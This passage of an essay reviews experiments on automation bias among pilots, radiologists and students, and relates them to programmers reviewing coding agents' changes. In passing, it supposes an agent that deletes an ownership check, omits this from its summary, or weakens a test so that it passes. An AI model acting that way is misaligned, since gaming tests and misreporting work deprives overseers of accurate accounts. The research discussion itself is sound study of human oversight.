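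The difference between the pilots' 55% and the students' 41% (2.44 out of six) doesn't show that professionals do worse, because the events and the flying were different. But the student experiment does give a reason to think that the pilots' omissions were largely due to the automation.

Adding a second person did not help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as crews, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Skitka adds that a parallel study of professional pilots also found the bias in two-person crews, though it did not compare them with pilots flying alone. The result for student pairs is discouraging for software teams that rely on a second reviewer, but the students acting as co-pilots also had to do multiplication problems, whereas a code reviewer can set other work aside.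 Attempts to train people out of the bias have had mixed results.

### When knowing the situation helps

The experiment most favourable to expertise tested how pilots respond to in-flight icing. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft lose lift or control, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

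Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than the pilots with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display, and greater when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

All of the participants were pilots, and this did not protect them from a wrong instruction. Familiarity with the particular kind of problem they faced does seem to have protected them to some extent. If programmers are similar, twenty years of experience might help a reviewer reject an agent's bad change to a payment system she knows, but help her much less with a codebase she first opened that morning. Years of experience, the usual measure of expertise, would not distinguish these cases.

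The difference between the displays also has a fairly direct counterpart in software. An agent that reports "this function may expose other customers' invoices" leaves the programmer to work out the fix, while one that presents a finished patch has already chosen it. The finished patch saves more work when it is right, but Sarter and Schroeder's results suggest it would also do more damage when it is wrong. Their study had nine pilots per group, so the exact size of the difference it measured between the displays deserves little weight.

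### Did the more experienced pilots do worse?

Citing the 1998 experiment, Jovchevski and colleagues write that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This claim, if correct, would count against the idea that experience protects against such errors. They present it as a warning against generalising from studies in which novices did worse, but they do not say how large the difference was.

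The claim fits Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop, since a pilot with more hours has seen the automation succeed more often. Mosier, who led the 1998 study, likewise writes that "experience can work against a pilot" in an electronic cockpit because, she argues, experienced people see what they expect to see.

Her evidence for this is the false memories, which do not quite establish it. They show that professional pilots can remember signs that were not there. Showing that experience was responsible would require a comparison with less experienced pilots who remembered fewer such signs, or remembered them less often. Without that comparison, the false memories could just as well be something that happens to anyone who makes a consequential decision and then has to explain it.

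Comparing omission errors between more and less experienced pilots is the right approach, but a small group of pilots can't support much of a conclusion. Even if experience and errors were unrelated, a sample of 20 pilots would show a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Testing several background characteristics makes it more likely that at least one will show such a correlation by chance. More experienced pilots also tend to be older and to have spent more years in older cockpits, and either might affect their errors. Every pilot in the experiment was a professional, so even a solid result would be weak evidence about how experts differ from beginners.

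The finding about the healthy engine is much stronger, because nearly all the pilots shut it down. If 20 out of 20 pilots do the same thing, the share of similar pilots who would do it in the same circumstances is unlikely to be below about 86%. The 1998 experiment is therefore strong evidence that experience does not prevent commission errors, but only weak evidence that it makes omission errors more common.

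Pilots' sense of accountability, unlike their experience, was related to how many errors they made. The researchers' attempt to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Having more to lose may not make experts more careful if they do not feel responsible for checking. However, the researchers found these links only after the fact, and conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

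### Simulators, gauges and code

All of these experiments took place in simulators, where mistakes can't kill anyone. That might make pilots careless, in which case the results exaggerate how badly they would do in the air. But pilots may also see more failures in an hour or two in a simulator than in years of flying, and participants in an experiment on automation have reason to suspect that the automation will behave oddly. Both should make them unusually alert, which would bias the results in the other direction. I don't know how to tell from the published results which effect is larger.

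These experiments are also hard to compare with coding because the malfunctions, such as a gauge in its red zone, were easy to recognise. In Skitka's experiment, students with no aid responded 97% of the time to the six events that the aid failed to announce to the other students. The untrained participants in the 1993 experiments caught nearly every malfunction when they had nothing else to do. Skill could therefore do little to help people recognise a malfunction and could only improve how often they looked for one.

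Finding a fault in code is much harder than finding one in the monitoring experiments. The wide gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that skill could help a great deal. The monitoring experiments are good evidence that experts do not always check, but they did not properly test whether expertise helps those who do. They therefore do not support the claim that senior programmers are no safer than beginners.

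Checking a gauge also takes only a few seconds, while reviewing a long code change may take an hour. Programmers therefore have more reason to skip checks, and skipping some of them will be sensible. But if professional pilots skip a check that takes seconds when an engine is at stake, it would be surprising if programmers reliably did one that takes an hour.

On the other hand, a reviewer can usually focus on one change, and the 1993 participants did very well when they had a single task. I'm cautious about finding this reassuring, because a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in single tasks too, mostly in medical diagnosis. Those tasks, like code review, require interpretation rather than a glance at a dial.

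The modern cockpit, as Mosier describes it, seems closer to programming than the gauges are. A pilot looking out of the window judges distance and height from many imperfect cues, and an experienced one can often tell at a glance that the approach looks right. When using instruments, the pilot has to compare settings, modes and readings step by step to make sure that they agree, and a single inconsistent detail can be fatal. Mosier thinks designers have made things worse by giving cockpits simple pictorial displays, which encourage pilots to glance at information that needs careful analysis.

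Her example is the Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft was in a different mode, in which a very similar-looking setting, "–33", commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

The invoice function with its missing ownership check is a similar case. It looks like many other functions that fetch a record and return it, so a programmer who has read many of them may be the most likely to accept it as correct. To notice the fault, she has to trace who is allowed to call the function. She does have one advantage over the pilot, whose display may hide the data he needs. She can still read the code itself if an agent's summary doesn't mention that the check was deleted.

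Whether experts check information may depend on how much time they have. In another experiment that Mosier describes, pilots had to diagnose problems from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. When it did, they took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it, as experts should. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

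## Experiments with clinicians at different levels of skill

Most of the pilot experiments included no beginners, so they can't show how much worse beginners would have done. Radiologists have compared levels of experience by showing the same wrong computer advice to doctors with a few weeks, a year, or more than a decade of practice.

### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. The radiologists used a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from no visible abnormality to probable cancer and helps decide the patient's next step. What appeared to be an AI system suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40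 were wrong.

Eleven of the radiologists had read mammograms for at most two months, and another eleven for about 13 months. The remaining five had about 11 years of experience according to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), or more than 15 according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. The inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly, the moderately experienced 81.3% and the very experienced 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong, but they were still more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced.

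Five people are a small group, but their lead over the moderately experienced is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A year of practice made much less difference. The five-point gap between the beginners and the moderately experienced could easily be due to chance, although the beginners followed the system more often when it suggested too high a grade.

The beginners also had little confidence in their own grading. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that they typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own grading skill at two. This fits Lee's work on trust and self-confidence.

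### How far accuracy falls, and how much remains

Dratsch and colleagues report no readings without the AI, so the drops of 37 percentage points for the very experienced and 60 for the beginners don't measure how far wrong advice pulled each group below what it could do alone. The beginners' 80% must be due in large part to the system's correct suggestions, since people with two months' practice would otherwise hardly match people with a decade's.

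Whether expertise protects against overreliance depends on the measure used. *Loss from baseline* is how far a group's accuracy falls below its unaided accuracy. *Remaining accuracy* is how often the group is still right when the tool is wrong. If wrong advice takes an expert from 90% to 60% and a novice from 50% to 40%, the expert has lost three times as many percentage points but is still far more accurate than the novice.

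A simple model gives a rough idea of the baselines in the mammography experiment. Suppose a radiologist adopts the system's grade in a share *f* of cases, whether or not it is right, and grades the rest herself with accuracy *a*. Then

accuracy when the AI is right = *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*

accuracy when the AI is wrong = (1 − *f*)*a*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f*, and dividing the second by 1 − *f* gives *a*. The last three columns below are estimates from this model, not findings from the experiment.

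| Experience | AI right | AI wrong | Follows the AI | Accuracy alone | Loss from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% | 30 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% | 32 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% | 26 points |

By these estimates, the very experienced clinicians followed the system much less often than the beginners did, but lost almost as much accuracy when it was wrong. An expert who follows a wrong suggestion usually gives up a correct answer, while a beginner would often have been wrong anyway.

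The model is crude. Radiologists presumably follow the AI more when they are unsure, in which case the experts gave up fewer correct answers than the table implies. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others. But the model shows why groups can differ greatly in their remaining accuracy and only slightly in how much accuracy they lost.

The right measure depends on the decision. A patient choosing a radiologist, or a manager choosing who should review an agent's code, should care about remaining accuracy, and experience clearly helps there. Someone deciding whether to give experts the tool needs to know how it changes their accuracy from baseline, including how much they gain when the tool is right.

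In the model, following the AI improves accuracy on average if the AI is right more often than the person would be alone. The AI was right on 70% of the 40 test images. Beginners' overall accuracy rose from an estimated 49% to 62% with its help, but the very experienced ended at 71%, about where they started. An imperfect tool can therefore greatly help novices without helping experts, even though experts are better at resisting its mistakes.

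### Experiments in which experience protected

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. The radiologists read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, as a baseline, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had flagged at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

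Without the software, all three experience groups rated about 60% of these falsely flagged places as certainly normal. With it, the share fell from 63% to 23% among trainees and from 60% to 47% among qualified radiologists, but stayed at 63% among specialists in neuroradiology. Because the groups started at about the same level, the specialists had both the smallest drop and the best result with the software.

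However, each group had only three people, and the correct answers came almost entirely from the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists, which may favour readers with the same training. The experiment also tested only false alarms, not missed aneurysms, although many of the readers trusted the software not to miss any.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even larger difference. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast imaging cases, each with an estimated risk of cancer, and made a second version of each case with a wrong estimate. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of each case. Among those in their first three years, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% with a sound estimate to 45.3% with a wrong one. Among those in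 their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a placement in breast radiology, it fell from 90.7% to 89.3%.

The senior trainees' confidence ratings suggest that they could tell the AI's good advice from its bad, rather than avoiding its errors by ignoring it altogether. They gave the sound estimates a median of five out of five and the wrong ones a median of one, while the junior trainees gave medians of four and three.

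These "advanced" trainees had at most five years of training, far less than the radiologists who got over half of the misleading mammograms wrong. One possible explanation is that the wrong estimates were easy to recognise. They differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the cases described the findings in words, so nobody had to spot them in an image.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested subtler errors, in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram grades by one category and showed the grades to six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own judgement, the least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong grades and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%. If each pair faced a third of the 180 such cases, the gap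 is seven decisions across four people. This is weak evidence about seniority, but it fits the idea that experts lose much of their protection when an error looks plausible.

Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI seemed to help more than experience did. When shown heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed 20.0% of the AI's wrong grades, a smaller share than the most experienced pair had followed without heatmaps. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

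In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate regardless of its apparent source. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice, and a colleague's confident comment may mislead code reviewers as easily as an AI's.

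### Ignoring good advice

People with less experience also gain more from a good tool. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a test in which 41 clinicians classified images to diagnose skin cancer, with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions raised accuracy by 17% among the least competent, 12% among the middle group and 6% among the most competent. *Man, Machine, or Both?* describes the same pattern in work by Tschandl and colleagues.

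Experts may gain less from AI advice because they have less to learn from it or because they ignore it. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* cites an experiment in which experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they felt confident, whereas inexperienced ones more often accepted advice that contradicted their own view. Ignoring the AI helps clinicians avoid its mistakes but also makes them miss its correct advice, so it shows good judgement only if they do it selectively.

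In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at four levels of seniority diagnosed rare blood diseases, first alone and then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians often failed to improve or got worse. These errors were ChatGPT's own, not planted by the researchers. The physicians probably found the suggestions easier to resist because they had all already committed to a diagnosis.

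Physicians can also be too resistant to AI advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Overreliance does not explain why the physicians with access did not make more use of the model's better answers. In a study that included only incorrect AI advice, the same resistance would have looked like good judgment.

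### Cancers the computer left unmarked

In the experiments described so far, the tools gave false information. The best medical evidence on omission errors comes from computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician reading it.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 professional readers from British screening centres to assess 60 cases, half of them cancers, with CAD software. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed. Another 19 readers with similar experience assessed the same cases without the software. The table gives the share of decisions in which readers correctly called the patient back for more tests.

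| What the software did | Readers without it | Readers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 46% | 21% |

The fall from 46% to 21% probably overstates the harm. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the comparison only after the first results surprised them. Readers with the software also did nine points worse on cancers it had marked correctly, a gap that may be due to chance but that missing marks cannot explain. If the groups differed by nine points for some unrelated reason, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points. The readers with the software were not obviously less skilled, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, against six of the 19 without it.

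Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the film. If we exclude six that experienced readers judged undetectable, the figures for unmarked cancers are 54% without the software and 33% with it, which is still a large gap.

Everyone who used the software had worked with it in an earlier trial, where it missed around three in ten cancers. In this trial it missed two in three, and the researchers had not told them about the change. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four believed it had missed the same proportion as before. Their experience with the tool had led them to expect a accuracy it no longer had. A programmer could make the same mistake if she has an agent build small web pages for a year and then expects it to be just as reliable when she first asks it to rewrite the billing system.

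The readers may have looked less, or they may have looked and dismissed what they saw. In a more recent eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also covers, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second in cancer cases that the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain on its own why readers would miss a large share of cancers.

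*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) suggests other ways readers could make the same error. A reader may notice a doubtful patch but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. Or she may start to require stronger evidence before calling a patient back, because she expects the software to catch what she misses. Neither requires laziness, and the effect appeared even among readers who said they distrusted the software. Treating a missing mark as evidence is also partly reasonable. The software put about two marks on the average case, many of them spurious, so an image without marks really was more likely to be healthy.

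Alberdi and colleagues did not compare readers by skill in 2004. Their experiment shows that professionals can be misled when a tool flags nothing, but not whether the most skilled are more or less vulnerable.

### Helping weaker readers and hindering stronger ones

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) examined that question using data from the earlier trial. Fifty readers had each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the software. The trial had found no significant effect on average, but Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that a benefit to some readers was cancelling out a harm to others.

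They measured each reader's skill by how well she separated cancers from healthy cases without the software:

skill = share of cancers called back − share of healthy cases called back

A reader who calls people back at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers estimated how the software's effect varied with the reader's skill and with how hard the cancer was to detect, measured by the share of readers who missed it unaided.

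In this analysis, the software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but it lowered the six most skilled readers' detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. Those six had caught 40.4% of the hardest cancers unaided, so with the software they caught about 26%, less than the 29.3% that the other readers caught unaided.

A plausible reason is that the software marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hard ones, so it gave no prompt or a misleading one in the cases where the best readers had something to add.

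However, the evidence is much weaker than the explanation. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line between the six readers and the other 44 after seeing where the software appeared to do harm. They also picked the six for doing well in the unaided readings, and people chosen for a good score tend to do a little worse next time, whatever tool they use. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because skill as they defined it had no significant correlation with the share of cancers a reader caught. But the six started 11 points ahead on the hard cancers, and if that lead was all luck, losing it would explain most of the 14.5-point drop. Luck probably explains some of the lead but not all of it, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis to be tested properly.

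### From mammograms to code

An automated code reviewer that misses a missing ownership check is like software that fails to mark a cancer on a scan. If the hypothesis about the best readers is right, senior engineers who see the automated review first could overlook faults they would otherwise have caught, and the faults the tool misses are the ones that most need an expert. Running the automated review after the engineer has formed her own view would avoid some of this. Alberdi and colleagues warn, though, that this takes extra time and that people may still be less careful because they know a second check is coming.

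A programmer can test a suspicion immediately, while a radiologist who suspects cancer has to send the patient for more tests. To find out whether the invoice function still checks ownership, for example, a programmer can log in as one customer and request another's invoice. Skill may therefore protect programmers more than it protects doctors, provided they suspect the right thing and bother to test it.

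But medical experience is also more specialised than most programming experience. A radiologist with ten years in breast screening has seen the same kind of image thousands of times, and the senior trainees who resisted the wrong risk estimates had all trained in breast imaging. As with the pilots who faced icing, familiarity with the particular problem may have protected them more than seniority did.

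Another difference is the rate of planted errors, which was between 30% and 50% in several of these experiments. Such experiments measure what happens when a tool fails, not whether it does harm overall. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%.

The most important difference from programming is that the clinicians had to look at every image and give an answer, whereas a programmer can approve a change without opening it. The experiments therefore measure how well people check, but provide very little evidence about how often they check when they don't have to. Even though they had to look at every scan, the neuroradiologists in Munich spent 23% less time on each one when they had the software.

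## Experiments on whether knowing the risk helps

The students in Skitka's first experiment knew that their automated aid could fail, and even thought it less reliable than it was. They still missed far more of the events it failed to report than students with no aid did. Knowing that a tool can fail does not seem to be enough to make people watch for its failures.

That knowledge is limited, though. A person may also have strict orders to check the tool, understand how people come to overrely on machines, or remember a time when this particular tool failed. Psychologists have tested whether each of these helps, mostly on students and occasionally on professionals.

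Students who said in a questionnaire at the end of Skitka's experiment that they felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map had made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. It is less clear whether doubting the aid helped. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but she writes in the text that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest.

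### Explaining the bias to people

Skitka's experiment with crews also compared three sets of instructions. All 144 students, working alone or in pairs, had heard the same warning about the aid as those in the first experiment. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. She gave the third group the same order and explained that people tend to overrely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

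The aid then gave six wrong instructions. Students who were free to check followed an average of 3.84 of them, students ordered to check followed 3.31, and students who had also heard the explanation followed 2.59. Neither the order alone nor a prompt that showed half of the students the word "Verify" next to every instruction made a significant difference. The order and the explanation together cut commission errors by a third, but students who received both still followed 43% of the instructions that the gauges or map contradicted.

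Because the third group also had the order, the explanation itself accounts only for the fall from 3.31 to 2.59, or about a fifth. Skitka reports this difference as statistically significant, but it seems fragile. If each group contained 32 individuals or pairs, the spread of scores she gives makes the difference only about one and a half times its standard error. The difference between the first and third groups is three times its standard error, so it is much safer to conclude that the order and explanation together helped than that the explanation did by itself.

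None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A conference abstract about this work reports that training did reduce omission errors. The abstract is probably mistaken, since training reduced commission errors but not omission errors according to both the full NASA report and the journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000).

The published pattern also makes sense, because an instruction from an aid can remind people of what they learned about following instructions blindly. When the aid gives no instruction, people have no such reminder and must keep watch on their own while steering. A programmer who has just read about automation bias may therefore check the agent's patch more carefully but still not consider what its summary left out.

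*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 2001) tested training about automation bias and prompts to verify on 48 professional pilots, and neither had a measurable effect. The pilots made up only 24 crews, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. They may also have had little to learn, since pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the 1998 experiment already believed that an alert alone did not justify doing so.

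### A warning compared with a failure

People may take a risk seriously only after experiencing it themselves. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which ran automatically until a valve leaked or a sensor failed. An automated aid then raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. To check the aid, students could click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. In an earlier session, they had learned to find and manage faults without the aid.

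Every student heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them and failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half, whom the experimenter told about the misses. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only the warning, 80% failed to respond to that fault before it became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. In the two minutes before each of the earlier faults, the second group had also opened more displays, about 19 a minute compared with about 14 for the warned group.

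When the aid missed another fault three faults later, 22% of the warned group made an omission error, against 18% of the others. Experiencing one missed alarm had apparently brought the warned group's error rate down to about that of the others. The percentages are rough because there were so few students, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one at the first missed alarm.

All of these students received the warning, so the experiment shows only how much they could still improve after it, not whether it helped. Skitka's crew experiment better tests the effect of instruction, and the Berlin experiment better tests what experience adds to instruction.

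### Why the protection was so narrow

On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave a wrong diagnosis, which the displays contradicted. Of all the students, 74% ordered the wrong repair. Those whose training had included missed alarms did no better than the rest.

One reason is that they had never seen a wrong diagnosis. They had learned in training that the alarm sometimes stays silent, but every diagnosis had been correct, and by the final fault they had seen 19 of them. They seem to have treated the alarm, which had a bad record, almost as a separate tool from the diagnosis, which had a good one. Lee and See describe this as functional specificity, and it is usually desirable. But 19 correct diagnoses in a row don't rule out a substantial error rate. Even if 15% of diagnoses were wrong, such a run would occur about 5% of the time.

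The two failures also call for different habits. Catching a missed alarm requires keeping watch when nothing seems wrong, while catching a wrong diagnosis requires checking it against the specific readings that would refute it. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had examined 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, and those it misled had examined 49%. Both groups had watched equally closely while the aid was silent, so being good at one kind of checking did not go with being good at the other.

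The pattern also holds in the other direction. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. However, Bahner and colleagues point out that Muir and Moray, working with another simulated plant in 1996, found that distrust spread from one function to others. Whether distrust spreads may depend on how separate the functions look to the user.

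Coding agents perform many functions. Suppose an agent deleted the ownership check from a programmer's invoicing code, and a customer complained. She will probably look for ownership checks for years, but the episode is much less likely to make her check whether the agent rounds sales tax correctly or has weakened a test to pass it. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the automation performs. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses, but very difficult for an agent that writes whole billing systems.

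### Meeting the right kind of failure

The same laboratory then tested whether seeing one wrong diagnosis protects people from following the next. Reichenbach and colleagues first reported this larger experiment, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes it more fully. All 88 students had passed a test of managing faults by hand, and all had been told to always cross-check the aid's diagnosis. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before making the error the researchers were interested in.

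Nine of the 44 students (20%) who had never seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis followed this one, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who had. With only 11 errors in total, the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Splitting the students by how long they had worked with the aid makes the result look less certain.

| | Misled after 5 correct diagnoses | Misled after 20 correct diagnoses |
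|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the two groups differed by one student. The protection may have been wearing off, or there may have been too few students to detect a lasting effect.

The results for the students' checking are more encouraging. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early examined 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, while the others examined 92.0%. The gap did not close over the two hours, and the more thorough group did not take detectably longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered. People seem able to regain trust in a tool and still keep checking it. If so, surveys of programmers'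 trust in their tools may be a poor measure of how well they check them.

The experiment did not support the idea that a long run of success makes people careless. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five, and they checked about as much at the end as at the beginning. This counts somewhat against the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, but two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work such effects build up over months and years.

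### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Orders and bad experiences both seem to get people to look at the information. But some of the students in Berlin looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They were about a fifth of those the aid misled in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, and five of the 11 it misled in the experiment with 88 students.

In the larger experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had been. Only one of the five students who had looked at everything could report the contradiction, and he could not explain clearly why he had ignored it. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the display had shown it well below normal. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could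 recall the readings they had checked.

The timing of clicks in another of Manzey's experiments suggests that these students were not paying attention when they looked at the display. They might instead have read it correctly and later misremembered it to fit their decision, as memory also deceived the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that had never been there. In the experiment that timed clicks, the aid misled 18 of the students who used it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error had slowed down sharply when a reading didn't fit, while those who were misled moved on as quickly as they did when the aid was right.

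Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It may explain why Skitka's order to verify had so little effect, since people who open a display because they were ordered to may still not take in what it shows. For the same reason, a log of a reviewer opening every file in a change is poor evidence that she understood it. The evidence is even weaker if her employer requires her to open the files, because she then has a reason to open them even if she doesn't plan to read them.

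Over time, Manzey's students sensibly stopped looking at readings that were helpful but not essential, and went on checking more than 90% of those that could show whether a diagnosis was right. Their checking became less complete mainly on the most complicated faults, where verifying a diagnosis meant intervening in the system and waiting to see what happened, and mainly among students whose aid would carry out the whole repair for them. The user of a coding agent that writes, runs and merges a large change is in much the same position, because reading the code may not be enough to verify the change and she may have to run it herself.

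### Holding people responsible

People might pay more attention if they expected to answer for their mistakes. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that students made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had found that holding professional pilots accountable did not reduce their errors, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer.

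These findings may differ because students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake, so telling them that they must justify their decisions changes their situation a great deal. Airline pilots already answer for their decisions every working day, so an experimenter can add little. If this is right, senior engineers are probably more like the pilots, and a new rule that reviewers are responsible for what they approve would do most for people who had not already thought of themselves as responsible.

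What people are accountable for also matters. The students did better when they were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. An engineer who is accountable mainly for how many features she ships has a reason to check less, no matter how responsible she feels.

Skitka's students who handed responsibility to the aid made more errors, but that may not be why they made them. They could easily have decided that the work was the aid's job after letting the aid do it.

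### Physicians who took a course in AI

Skitka's training was a short briefing before a laboratory task, but real training can be much more extensive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

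Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered set and 76.1% with the faulty set. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

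The average understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the faulty set was sound. If all of the loss came from the three faulty cases, the physicians did about 28 points worse on those than they would have done with the unaltered recommendations. A 20-hour course in critical evaluation did not fully protect them from faulty advice.

But the trial had no group without the course, so we can't tell whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 28 points, or many more. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap comes from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

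A related trial suggests how large that help can be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan with similar training worked through cases either with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice raised scores by about as much in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received bad advice scored roughly what they would have with none. The trials used different physicians and perhaps different cases, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, the 14 points should not be read as how much AI lowers trained physicians' scores.

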